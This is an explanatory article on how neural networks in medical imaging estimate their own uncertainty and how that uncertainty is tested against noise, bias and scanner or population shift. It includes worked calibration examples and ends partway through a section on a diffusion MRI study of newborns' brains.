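# Using a neural network's predicted uncertainty to flag noise, bias and domain shift in medical imaging

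## What the uncertainty is asked to warn about

Predicted uncertainty is a number that a neural network gives alongside its answer to indicate how far that answer may be from the truth. In medical imaging, the answer might be a diagnosis, the outline of a tumour, or a property of tissue such as its myelin content. Doctors and hospitals could use the number to decide which answers to check. An answer can be wrong because the patient's scan is noisy or because it differs from the scans used to train the network. Some networks also consistently err in one direction.

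### From image to estimate

A digital scan is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, or for each voxel (a small block of tissue) in a three-dimensional scan. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable constants, often millions of them, that turns those numbers into an estimate. To train the network, developers collect scans paired with answers from experts or laboratory tests, called training data, and a computer adjusts the constants until the estimates come close to those answers.

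Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the procedure in its standard form. For a scan x_i with the answer y_i, the network's estimate is f(x_i), and a common penalty is the squared difference between the two. Training looks for the f with the smallest average penalty over the n examples:

(1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))²

A hospital cares about a different average, the one over its future patients, which nobody can compute in advance. The training average can stand in for it only if future patients come from the same population as the training examples. Developers test networks on scans kept out of training, but a random sample of a collection shares the collection's peculiarities. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a million-dollar contest in 2017 to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The scans came from smokers without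 recent illnesses such as pneumonia. In an ordinary hospital, the winning network might mistake signs of another disease for cancer, and testing on the contest's own scans would not reveal this error.

The true answer is also not available when the patient arrives. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up may provide it later, but only for some patients. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) write in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that checking a network in use against true answers is attractive but often infeasible because those answers are missing.

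Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) point out in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, that a standard classifier gives every image a set of scores that add up to one, even when the image is quite unlike the training data. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the case is familiar. They add that an uncertain answer can prompt a second reading or another test, whereas a confident wrong answer gives nobody a reason to order either.

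### Noise, bias and domain shift

Noise is random error in the measurement, so two scans of the same patient with the same settings will have slightly different pixel values. In CT, noise grows as the radiation dose falls. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* describes a test of a commercial detector on a phantom, a physical model of a patient's head with aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in three places. The investigators scanned it at many doses and reconstructed the images with two methods. The detector was stable at medium doses but became inconsistent below 7 or 8 milligray, depending on the reconstruction, although neuroradiologists could see all three aneurysms at any dose above 2 milligray. With one of the reconstructions, the detector also became inconsistent above 14 milligray, where the images should be less noisy, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

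Bias is an error that keeps the same direction when the measurement is repeated. The detector marked the phantom's middle cerebral artery aneurysm in 92.9% of cases and its basilar artery aneurysm in 2.4%, a crude example of bias that averaging over more scans would not have corrected.

Van Lune, Fuderer and colleagues (2026) give a more exact example in *Retrospective macromolecular pool fraction mapping from conventional clinical MRI*. Their network estimates the share of hydrogen nuclei bound to large molecules, which falls where nerve fibres have lost their myelin. They trained one version without any scans from a particular MRI sequence (a programme of radio pulses), then applied it to 653 sessions that used that sequence. Its average for white matter was 0.126, while the full network, which had trained on the sequence, gave 0.186 for the same sessions. The low estimates varied little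 between sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The difference of about a third is close to the size of the disease effect, since in patients with demyelinating disease the full network put lesions 35.6% below normal-looking white matter. The two averages cannot both be right, though 0.186 may also be somewhat off, because there was no direct measurement to compare against.

Bias can also mean that a network performs unequally across patient groups defined by age, sex or race. Dombrowski and colleagues use the word mainly in this sense, which we call subgroup bias.

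Domain shift is any difference between the data used to train a network and the data it processes in use. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a prostate cancer network that researchers train on high-resolution images from a 3-tesla scanner, mostly of younger men. A clinic then uses the network on images of older men from a conventional 1.5-tesla scanner, so both the images and the prostates differ from those in the training data.

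These categories overlap, since noise and domain shift are properties of the input that can cause bias in the network's predictions. In the myelin example, an unfamiliar MRI sequence caused the bias. A domain shift can also make the predictions more scattered, or leave them as good as before.

### The kinds of domain shift

Castro and colleagues sort domain shifts into five kinds, according to which link has changed in the chain from the patient's body to the image and the label.

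| Kind of shift | What differs from the training data | Example | What happens to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Scanner, protocol, settings or reconstruction | 3-tesla research scans, then a 1.5-tesla clinic | The same body gives a different image |
| Population | Age, sex, ethnicity, habits | A network for adults, applied to children | Images differ because the bodies do |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Mostly benign cases, then mostly malignant ones | Each image looks as before, in a different mix |
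| Manifestation | How the disease shows in the body | A disease that takes a different physical form | Images of diseased patients differ |
| Labelling ("annotation shift" in the literature) | The rule or the person behind the label | Two hospitals with different grading thresholds | Nothing |

Only acquisition shift changes the image while the body stays the same. Population shift also changes how images look, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) group the two together and treat prevalence shift separately in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. *From Adults to Children* (2026), which compares chest X-ray networks, treats age as a population shift that affects both how the images look and the mix of findings.

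Predicted uncertainty that is computed from the image cannot detect a pure labelling shift, in which the same image would receive a different label. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, describes two hospitals that apply different thresholds before moving a borderline case into a more severe grade, although the patient's condition is the same. Dombrowski and colleagues mention a change over time, in which patchy shadows on a chest X-ray that doctors would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia might be labelled COVID-19 after 2020. The network computes both its estimate and its uncertainty from the image, so identical images give identical outputs. A single scan also doesn't show how many other patients are ill, so its uncertainty cannot reveal a change in prevalence, though such a change may show up across several hundred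 scans.

Hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* lists the shifts between three sources of mammograms. In the test set from Duke University, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a collection from the company iCAD. Compared with Duke's patients, Emory's were younger and a larger share were Black, while iCAD's were older.

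The kind of shift matters because the remedies differ. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, a light recalibration of the outputs often corrects for a change in prevalence, but it can make the problem much worse if the images have changed instead. A hospital therefore can't choose the right remedy from an alarm that shows only that something has changed.

### How much a change of scanner costs

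Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest controlled comparison across types of scan in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*. They split each of seven public datasets (four of CT, two of MRI and one of chest X-rays) into two groups by scanner manufacturer. They then trained a separate network on each group and tested it on new patients from both groups, which gives fourteen settings. They repeated everything ten times with different random splits. They measured performance by AUROC, here the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

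Performance fell in eleven of the fourteen settings. The average drop was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that CT is affected least because its scan settings are far more standardised, whereas an MRI operator can change several timings and angles that alter the contrast between tissues.

The direction of the result is convincing, but the ranking of the three types is less so. One prostate case dominates the MRI average: a network trained on Siemens scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505, which is chance level, when tested on scans from other makers. Training on the other makers' scans and testing on Siemens scans gave a loss of only 0.035. Without the Siemens-trained case, the average MRI loss drops to 0.034, half that of X-ray, and the X-ray average comes from a single dataset with losses of 0.018 and 0.116. Many of the smaller differences are also well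 within the spread between repeated runs. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres, so a change of maker may also have involved some change of hospital.

Newer measurements point the same way, with a good deal of variation.

- *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) reports on a network that identifies how a laboratory preserved a tissue sample. Its accuracy was 89% on slides from its own scanner, 81% on another model by the same maker, and 56% and 50% on scanners from two other makers. The hospitals differed as well.
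- *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) compares methods that look for lesions in MRI. With large lesions, a change of scanner significantly hurt most methods that work by reconstructing a healthy-looking brain. It left methods that compare learned image features largely unaffected. The size of the lesion mattered more than the scanner.
- In *White Matter Infarct Detection with Transformer and Auto-ML-Derived Models*, a network that outlines strokes on MRI scored 0.611 on its own data and between 0.24 and 0.41 on an independent set. The score is the Dice index, which measures the overlap with a reference outline from 0 to 1. Scanners, sequences and patients all differed, so nobody can say how much of the loss belongs to each.
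- A CT study of pneumonia in ventilated patients, *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification*, found almost no difference between makers, with median Dice scores of 0.829, 0.832 and 0.850. The groups were small, but the result fits the pattern for CT.

A network's performance sometimes drops only slightly at a new hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found only six studies to include, and several of them reported small losses. One chest CT network's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and a commercial prostate MRI system's fell from 0.95 to 0.91.

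The scanner's manufacturer may also be the wrong thing to monitor. When van Lune and colleagues trained their myelin network on one MRI sequence, it gave nearly the same white-matter average on Philips and Siemens scanners running that sequence (0.182 and 0.183). The large error appeared when a Philips scanner ran a different sequence. A hospital could therefore cause a serious acquisition shift by updating a protocol on the same scanner.

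### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Researchers usually divide predicted uncertainty into two parts. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the input, such as a noisy scan or a tumour edge so blurred that experts would draw it in different places. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, for instance because its training data included few similar scans.

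*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference between data and model uncertainty with a simulated curve. Points scatter around the curve along its whole length, which represents data uncertainty. Model uncertainty appears past the last training points, where the range of plausible predictions keeps widening.

More training data can reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty, as *Principle-Guided Supervision for Interpretable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) explains. Extra training scans will not sharpen a blurred edge in one patient's image, although a better scan of that patient might.

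The hope behind uncertainty flags rests on this division. *MedFormer-UR* (2026) gives the usual account, in which image noise, low contrast and unclear boundaries contribute to data uncertainty, while rare diseases and shifts between scanners or institutions contribute to model uncertainty. If that holds in practice, a hospital could treat high data uncertainty as a sign of noise and high model uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar scans. But the computed values need not match these causes, since a new scanner may simply produce noisier images and so raise data uncertainty. Some researchers now use a third category, "distributional" uncertainty, for the mismatch between training and use, which suggests that domain shift does not fit neatly into the other two.

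Neither kind of uncertainty obviously corresponds to bias. Suppose every expert who prepared the training data drew tumours two millimetres too small. The network would learn to do the same. Its outlines would closely match the training outlines, and a second network trained on the same scans would produce similar ones, so both kinds of uncertainty could be low while every outline was wrong. More data from the same experts would not correct the error. Both kinds of uncertainty measure spread, either among the possible answers for one scan or among the predictions of several networks, and a bias can shift all of these in the same direction without increasing the spread.

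Experiments have to show how well predicted uncertainty warns of noise, bias and domain shift. One study tested all three warnings together on scans of newborns' brains, using diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water through tissue. Does data uncertainty rise reliably as a scan gets noisier? Does model uncertainty rise when the scanner, protocol or patients change, and does it rise most where the network's answers get worse? Can any of the network's outputs reveal a bias, or does that always require an outside measurement? If a network can be wrong when its predicted uncertainty is low, how should a hospital set its alarm thresholds, and which decisions can it safely base on the alarms?

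## How a network computes an uncertainty and how it is checked

Different methods of computing a neural network's uncertainty measure different things. Some add an output to the network and train that output on the network's own errors. Others run several versions of the network and measure how far their answers differ. The extra computation ranges from almost none to five times the training.

### A variance output

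A network that measures a tissue property normally gives one number for an input x, the estimate μ(x). Developers can add another output, the variance v(x), whose square root σ(x) has the same units as the estimate. The difficulty is how to train it, because the training data contain correct answers but no correct variances. The usual solution is to treat μ(x) and v(x) as the centre and spread of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The computer then adjusts the network until the known answers are as probable as possible under the curves. In practice it minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one training example with answer y is, up to a constant,

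L = ½ [ log v(x) + (y − μ(x))² / v(x) ]

The fraction penalises errors, but less when the variance is large. The logarithm grows with the variance, so the network cannot minimise the loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere.

To see where the balance lies, imagine many training examples with the same input x but different answers. If A is the average of (y − μ(x))² over them, their average loss is ½ [log v + A/v]. Its slope with respect to v is ½ [1/v − A/v²], which is zero when v = A. The best variance is therefore the expected squared error at that input, and this splits into two terms:

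v(x) = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − μ(x))²

Var(y | x) measures how much the answers for input x vary, and E[y | x] is their average. Suppose the answers for a scan have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the network's estimate is 0.04 from their average. The best variance is then 0.0009 + 0.0016 = 0.0025, so σ is 0.05.

Both terms are averages over the training distribution. Neither includes an error that all the training answers share, such as tumour outlines that every expert drew too small. Training also does not determine v(x) for scans unlike any in the training data. Although researchers call v(x) data uncertainty, the squared term is the network's error and is unrelated to noise in the scan.

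A large network can reproduce its training answers almost exactly, so its training errors shrink towards zero and its predicted variance shrinks with them. On new patients the errors are larger, but the variance stays small. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*. For one network that estimated age from images of the hand, intervals that should have contained 90% of the true ages contained about 50%. Stopping the training earlier would have kept the variances in line with the errors but made the age estimates less accurate.

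The same loss can slow down the learning of the estimate. At each training step, the correction to μ(x) is proportional to (y − μ(x)) / v(x). A scan with ten times the predicted standard deviation gets a hundredth of the correction for the same error, so a network that assigns a large variance to difficult scans early on may never learn to measure them well. A common remedy is the β-weighted loss:

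L_β = [v(x)^β] · L

The square brackets mean that the computer treats the factor as a fixed number when computing the corrections. With β = 0 this is the plain loss, and with β = 1 the estimate is corrected as it would be under an ordinary squared error. With the usual compromise of β = 0.5, the scan in the example gets a tenth of the correction instead of a hundredth. The best value of v(x) stays the same.

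The remedy does not always preserve accuracy. In *The segmentation ceiling*, Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026) used β = 0.5 for a network that estimates the ejection fraction from heart ultrasound videos. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The network explained 80.3% of the variation between patients without a variance output, but only 75.5% with one.

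### Adding the variance to a finished network

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) avoid that cost in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* by training the variance separately. Their procedure starts with a network that developers have already trained to give estimates only, and leaves it unchanged. A network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The researchers run held-out cases (cases that played no part in the training) through the network and record the list z_l(x) from each layer l. For each layer they then fit a simple formula,

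v_l(x) = softplus(w_l · z_l(x))

where w_l is a list of weights and softplus is a function that keeps the result positive. The fit uses the likelihood loss above. Finally, they average the bell curves from all the layers, which share the same centre and differ only in width.

Because the cases are new to the network, its errors on them are realistic and the variance does not collapse. The early layers matter because a network trained only to give estimates may discard information that does not help it make them. For instance, if a network learns to measure a tumour equally well in grainy and clean scans, its last layer might no longer contain any information about the grain.

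The method did about as well as networks that learn both outputs together, and often better. In a test on estimating age from photographs, it had a likelihood loss of 3.25, against 3.32 for the β-weighted loss, with almost the same accuracy. It did worse on house prices (0.519 against 0.434). For one molecular property, 200 held-out cases were enough to beat the alternatives. A hospital could collect that many, but the tests used molecules, faces and tabular data, so the number may not carry over to scans.

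### Dropout and ensembles

A variance output comes from a single network, so it cannot measure how much the prediction depends on randomness in training. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles address this by comparing several predictions for the same scan.

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal units at each training step, so that the output does not depend too heavily on any few of them. Developers normally turn it off when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same scan through the network many times and take the variance of the estimates as the model uncertainty. This method needs only one trained network but many runs per scan. The heart study used 20, and *Diffusion Tensor Estimation with Uncertainty Calibration* (Karimi, Warfield and Gholipour, 2021), which studied newborns' brains, used 100.

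The spread depends on where in the network developers apply dropout and on how many units they switch off. In the heart study by Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues, the spread did not correlate with the actual errors and was almost the same for every video. But they applied dropout only immediately before the last layer, so their result is weak evidence against the method in general. Laves and colleagues combined dropout with a variance output and found that the average error fell steadily as they removed the cases with the highest total uncertainty.

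To build a deep ensemble, developers train several networks, typically five, on the same data from different random starting values. Every network processes each scan, and the variance of their estimates is the measure of model uncertainty. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, which is a lot for a large three-dimensional network but very little for a small network that handles one voxel at a time.

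The extra computation an ensemble needs often improves the results. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 combinations of methods on networks that outlined lung nodules on CT, throat tumours on MRI and the optic nerve in photographs of the eye. Ensembles did best on most tasks, probably because their networks are trained separately, while the dropout versions all come from a single network. Dropout did slightly better than the other methods that need little computation. But ensembles are not always well calibrated. In three of the four medical tasks tested by Laves and colleagues, an ensemble's uncertainties matched its errors less closely than those of a single network with dropout did, even before any correction.

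### Outputs with more detail than a variance

A bell curve has a single, symmetrical peak, which doesn't suit some measurements. Consagra, Ning and Rathi (2024) show this for diffusion MRI in *A Deep Learning Approach to Multi-Fiber Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification*. They simulated two kinds of white matter that differ considerably in how fast water moves outside the nerve fibres. At a signal-to-noise ratio of about 16, the signals from the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fitted 100 noisy signals from one kind with a conventional method, the average error was nearly as large as the difference between the two kinds. If a signal could come from either of two tissues, a single bell curve might be centred halfway between them, at a value that neither tissue has.

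A mixture density network outputs a full distribution by predicting the weights, centres and variances of several bell curves, whose sum can be lopsided or have more than one peak. Training uses the likelihood of this combined distribution. In *A Comprehensive Framework for Uncertainty Quantification of Voxel-wise Supervised Models*, Casali, Brusaferri and colleagues (2025) built an ensemble of five such networks, with ten bell curves for each measurement. The networks use diffusion MRI to estimate how water spreads through tissue and how blood moves through its capillaries.

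On simulated scans, the extra detail helped with two of the three quantities. For the diffusion coefficient, the average width of the 90% intervals fell from 10.5% to 7.6% of the possible range, and the share of intervals containing the true value moved closer to 90%. For the speed of blood movement, the hardest quantity to measure, both versions gave intervals about half as wide as the whole range, and the single bell curve was better calibrated.

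Quantile outputs give the ends of an interval directly. For example, a network might output the two values below which 5% and 95% of the true answers should fall. For a quantile τ and an output q, the loss is τ(y − q) if the true answer y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. With τ = 0.95, a true answer above the output adds 19 times as much loss as one the same distance below. This pushes the output upwards, and the average loss is lowest when 95% of the answers lie below it. The method needs one network and one run, and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. But like a variance output, it reflects only the scatter that the network has learned from its training data.

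Classifiers need no extra output, because they already give a probability p_i for each possible answer. Their uncertainty is usually the entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

For a choice between benign and malignant, entropy is 1 bit when both probabilities are 0.5, 0.29 bits when they are 0.95 and 0.05, and zero when one of them is 1. A network that outlines a tumour classifies every pixel, so developers have to combine the entropies of all the pixels into a single score for the scan. A plain average gives large tumours higher scores because they have long edges, where the entropy is high. Christensen and colleagues therefore divided the total entropy by the length of the outline, which worked best for lung nodules and made less difference for the throat and eye images.

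| Method | What it adds to the estimate | Training | Runs for each scan | What it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | A variance | One network | 1 | Data uncertainty |
| Variance added afterwards | A variance | A small fit on held-out cases | 1 | Data uncertainty |
| Mixture density network | A full distribution | One network | 1 | Data uncertainty |
| Quantile outputs | The ends of an interval | One network | 1 | Data uncertainty |
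| Entropy of one classifier | One score from its probabilities | Nothing extra | 1 | Data uncertainty |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The spread of repeated answers | One network | Usually 10 to 100 | Model uncertainty |
| Deep ensemble | The spread between networks | About five networks | About 5 | Model uncertainty |

### Splitting the total into two parts

Developers often give every network in an ensemble a variance output so that the ensemble provides both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose three networks measure a tissue property in the same voxel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

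| | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.42 | 0.0016 |
| Network B | 0.45 | 0.0025 |
| Network C | 0.51 | 0.0019 |

The data part is the average of the variances, (0.0016 + 0.0025 + 0.0019) / 3 = 0.0020. The model part is the variance of the estimates. They average 0.46 and differ from that average by 0.04, 0.01 and 0.05, so their variance is (0.0016 + 0.0001 + 0.0025) / 3 = 0.0014. The two parts add up to a total variance of 0.0034, which gives a standard deviation of 0.058. The ensemble's answer for this voxel is 0.46 ± 0.058.

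With so few networks, the model part is only a rough estimate. Statisticians often estimate the variance of a small sample by dividing by one less than the number of values. Dividing by two here would raise the model part to 0.0021 and the total standard deviation to 0.064.

A classifier's uncertainty can be split in a similar way. The total is the entropy of the networks' average probabilities, the data part is the average of the networks' separate entropies, and the model part is the difference. If two networks both give a 50% chance of cancer, the total is 1 bit, all of it in the data part. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each network's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the model part is the remaining 0.71 bits.

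### Whether the parts mean noise and ignorance

The arithmetic of the split holds for any set of networks, whatever caused their variances or disagreements. But researchers dispute whether the data part measures noise and whether the model part measures what the networks have not learned.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that the model part leaves out too much. They trained an ensemble of ten networks on points from a curve that wiggles steeply at one end, where the data had almost no noise. All ten networks smoothed over the wiggles in much the same way. The data part rose at that end because the variance outputs had absorbed the error, as the formula for v(x) predicts. The model part stayed low because the networks agreed. Both parts were therefore misleading where the estimates were worst, although the total did rise.

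The networks in an ensemble share one set of training data, so their disagreement shows the effect of random starting values but not how the answer would have changed with a different sample of patients. To measure the effect of the sample, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 separate training sets and trained ten networks on each. The estimates varied more across all these networks than within the ordinary ensemble. They recommend treating the model part of the uncertainty as a lower limit and testing for bias separately.

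*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies to this argument. It proves that if the spread of a set of networks is correctly calibrated, the spread cannot also contain the bias, so both works agree that disagreement among the networks does not reveal bias. Unlike the earlier work, the reply holds that the model part of the uncertainty can still be trustworthy for particular inputs, provided that someone has checked its calibration. This check is hard for a hospital, which cannot generate 20 fresh sets of patients to check against.

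Other critics have found that the data and model parts of the uncertainty are strongly correlated. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a benchmark on small photographs in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 for a range of methods. A paper on language-model agents, also titled *Position* (2025), reports an almost perfect correlation for an ensemble trained on a larger photo collection. In such cases the data part is about as good as the model part at picking out unfamiliar images, so having both adds little.

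A high correlation between the two parts does not prove that the split has failed, because blurred images may also be the rarest in the training data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* makes this point and favours a stricter test, in which researchers change one source of uncertainty and check that the part meant to measure the other does not change. Deep ensembles come closest to passing, but no current method fully passes.

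The data and model parts of the uncertainty get mixed up for at least three reasons. One is that they add up to the total entropy, which cannot exceed 1 bit when there are two possible answers. If the data part is 0.9 bits, the model part can be at most 0.1, however little the networks have learned. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) finds that plots of one part against the other follow a curve that comes from the formulas themselves.

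Another reason is that large networks tend to agree with one another even when they lack relevant training data. In the comparison by Christensen and colleagues, every method with a model part had one that averaged less than a fifth of the data part, so the total was almost the same as the data part. Multiplying the model part by a constant to give it more weight did not help.

The last reason is that a poor scan can also be unlike the training data. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), which combines several programs that outline a part of the brain, notes that lower image quality may move a scan away from the training data of some programs more than others. The programs then disagree more, so noise raises the model part. Casali and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations. When the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 25 to 100,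 the model part for blood movement fell from 2.0% to 1.2% of the range, with the same networks and training data.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) tries to keep the two parts separate from the start by training them in different branches of a network with different targets. The data branch learns how much human labellers disagree, and the model branch learns the errors that more training could remove. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two parts on five benchmarks with ambiguous labels, without loss of accuracy. The method requires labels from several people for each case, which few medical collections have.

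For now, the safest course is to treat each part of the uncertainty as a score and test what it detects. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumours, recommends testing whether the split helps in each application, because a split that works in a controlled setting may fail on real medical data. The total uncertainty can be enough when one source dominates, but it is less useful when ambiguous scans and unfamiliar scans both raise it.

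### Checking the uncertainty against known errors

All the checks compare predicted uncertainties with actual errors, so they need cases with known answers. Developers run them on test data or simulations before a hospital uses the network.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true answer lies inside the predicted interval. If the interval is μ(x) ± 2σ(x) and the errors follow a bell curve, coverage should be about 95%. In the heart study it was 74%, so the uncertainties were too small. Very wide intervals easily achieve high coverage, so researchers also report the average width and prefer the narrower of two sets with the same coverage.

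Expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) tests whether the size of the uncertainty matches the size of the error at every level. The researcher sorts the cases by predicted uncertainty and divides them into bins. For each bin j there are two figures: RMV_j, the square root of the average predicted variance, and RMSE_j, the square root of the average squared error. In the version that Karimi and colleagues use, larger bins count for more:

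ENCE = Σ_j (n_j / n) · |RMV_j − RMSE_j| / RMV_j

Here n_j is the number of cases in the bin and n is the total. A score of zero means the two figures agree in every bin.

A network can get a perfect score and still be useless for flagging scans. Suppose it measures the diameter of lesions. In the 90% of scans where the patient lay still, its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm. In the 10% where the patient moved, the standard deviation is 5 mm. The average squared error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4 mm², so the typical error over all scans is √3.4, or 1.84 mm. The table compares three sets of uncertainties for the same diameter estimates.

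| Predicted uncertainty σ | Coverage of ±2σ | Average width of ±2σ | ENCE | Can a threshold pick out the scans with movement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 mm for every scan | 95% | 7.4 mm | 0 | No |
| 1 mm if still, 5 mm if moved | 95% | 5.6 mm | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 mm if still, 2.5 mm if moved | 68% | 2.8 mm | 1 | Yes |

The constant passes because all the cases fall into one bin, where the average is right. Its overall coverage is also correct, because nearly 100% of the scans without movement lie inside the interval, which makes up for only 54% of the scans with movement doing so. But every scan has the same score, so any threshold flags all of them or none. The uncertainties in the bottom row are half as large as they should be and fail both calibration tests, yet they would flag movement perfectly. Similarly, if 10% of patients have a disease, a classifier that gives every patient a 10%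 chance is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

Karimi and colleagues recognise this weakness of ENCE and propose another measure, the area under the coverage-width curve. To compute it, they multiply every uncertainty σ by a factor β, raise β from zero, and plot coverage against average width up to a chosen maximum. The area lies between 0 and 1, and a good set of intervals should reach high coverage while still narrow. Multiplying every σ by the same number leaves the area unchanged, so the measure cannot detect errors of scale.

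They prefer this area partly because they think it does not give good scores to meaningless uncertainties, as ENCE can. In the lesion example, however, it does. With a maximum average width of 8 mm, the constant scores 0.75 and the correct uncertainties score 0.72. The constant scores higher because it uses little of its width on the rare scans with movement, and so covers the common ones at a smaller average width. If the maximum width is very large, the two scores become equal. The area is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report a constant's score on the same data.

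Rank correlation tests whether cases with higher predicted uncertainty also have larger errors. The researcher ranks the cases by predicted uncertainty and again by the size of the error, then correlates the two rankings. A result of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A network that predicts the same uncertainty for every case fails the test because it produces no ranking. This test is closer to what flagging requires, because a threshold divides the ranking in two.

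Even ideal uncertainties do not have a correlation of 1 with the size of the error, because a scan with a large expected error can still give a nearly correct answer by chance. In the lesion example, the correct uncertainties have an ordinary correlation of 0.65 with the size of the error. The heart network's correlation was 0.29. At that level, predictions for a group of high-uncertainty videos are less accurate on average than the rest, but the correlation is too weak to judge a single patient by.

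### Correcting the scale

When uncertainties have the right order but the wrong size, developers can correct them without retraining the network. They collect a calibration set, which consists of cases with known answers that the network has not trained on, and multiply every σ by a single factor:

s = √[ (1/n) Σ (y_i − μ(x_i))² / σ(x_i)² ]

If the errors are on average twice as large as predicted, s is 2. Multiplying the bottom row of the lesion table by 2 would give the correct uncertainties. In the four tasks of Laves and colleagues, the factors for total uncertainty ranged from 1.26 to 3.98, so every network's predicted uncertainty was too low. In the heart study, a single factor raised coverage from 74% to 93%. The correction changes neither the estimates nor the ranking of the cases by uncertainty, so it cannot improve a flag that picks out the wrong scans.

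Isotonic regression can correct each level of predicted uncertainty by a different amount. The researcher bins the calibration cases by predicted uncertainty and finds the actual error in each bin. The method then fits the closest curve to these errors that never goes down. Suppose four bins of equal size have predicted uncertainties of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 mm and actual errors of 0.8, 1.4, 1.2 and 2.6 mm. The middle two errors are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average and gives corrected values of 0.8, 1.3, 1.3 and 2.6 mm. For a new scan, the fitted curve converts the network's predicted uncertainty into a corrected value.

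Karimi and colleagues use this method because their network's uncertainties were off by a proportion that varied with the uncertainty's size, and the pattern was similar from scan to scan. Unlike scaling by a single factor, the method can improve the area under the coverage-width curve, but it cannot reverse the order of the uncertainties. If the errors were largest where the predicted uncertainty was smallest, the closest curve that never goes down would be a flat line. The correction would then assign the same uncertainty everywhere, which would be well calibrated but useless as a flag.

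More flexible corrections need more data. Laves and colleagues tried a small neural network in place of the single factor. On their smallest dataset, breast tissue with 600 images for calibration, the small network raised one network's calibration error from 0.11 to 0.36, while the single factor raised it to 0.15. Jordahn and colleagues found that isotonic regression was not significantly better than a single factor for the networks they compared. A single factor is a sensible first choice when a hospital has only a few hundred cases.

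Both methods assume that new scans will resemble the calibration set. Suppose a corrected network has 95% coverage, and the hospital then buys a scanner that triples the network's errors but leaves its σ unchanged. Coverage falls to 49%, and the correction doesn't detect the drop. Conformal prediction, which uses calibration cases to set interval widths with a mathematical guarantee of coverage, has the same limitation. Gheiji and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change of scanner breaks that condition because the new cases all come after the old ones.

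## The diffusion MRI study that tested all three warnings

Karimi and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty of one network, which analyses diffusion MRI scans of newborns' brains, could reveal noise, bias and domain shift. They concluded in 2021 that it can help find all three. Their evidence is strongest for domain shift, because two of the uncertainty scores were higher for every scan of an older child than for any training scan. They tested noise on only three babies. They confirmed the bias by comparing the network's estimates with a reference, but the high uncertainty in the same places may have a cause other than bias.

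### What the network measures

Water in the brain moves more easily along a bundle of nerve fibres than across it, so diffusion MRI can show which way the fibres run. For each measurement, the scanner applies a magnetic gradient in one direction, q. The faster water moves in that direction, the weaker the signal becomes. The diffusion tensor, D, is a simple model of this loss:

S / S₀ = exp(−b qᵀDq)

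S is the signal with the gradient, S₀ is the signal without it, and b is the strength of the diffusion weighting. D is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix defined by six numbers. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives a linear equation in those numbers, so six measurements in well-chosen directions are just enough to find them.

The tensor gives the rates of diffusion along three perpendicular axes, d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ d₃. Karimi and colleagues derive three quantities from it:

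- The fibre direction is the axis with the fastest diffusion.
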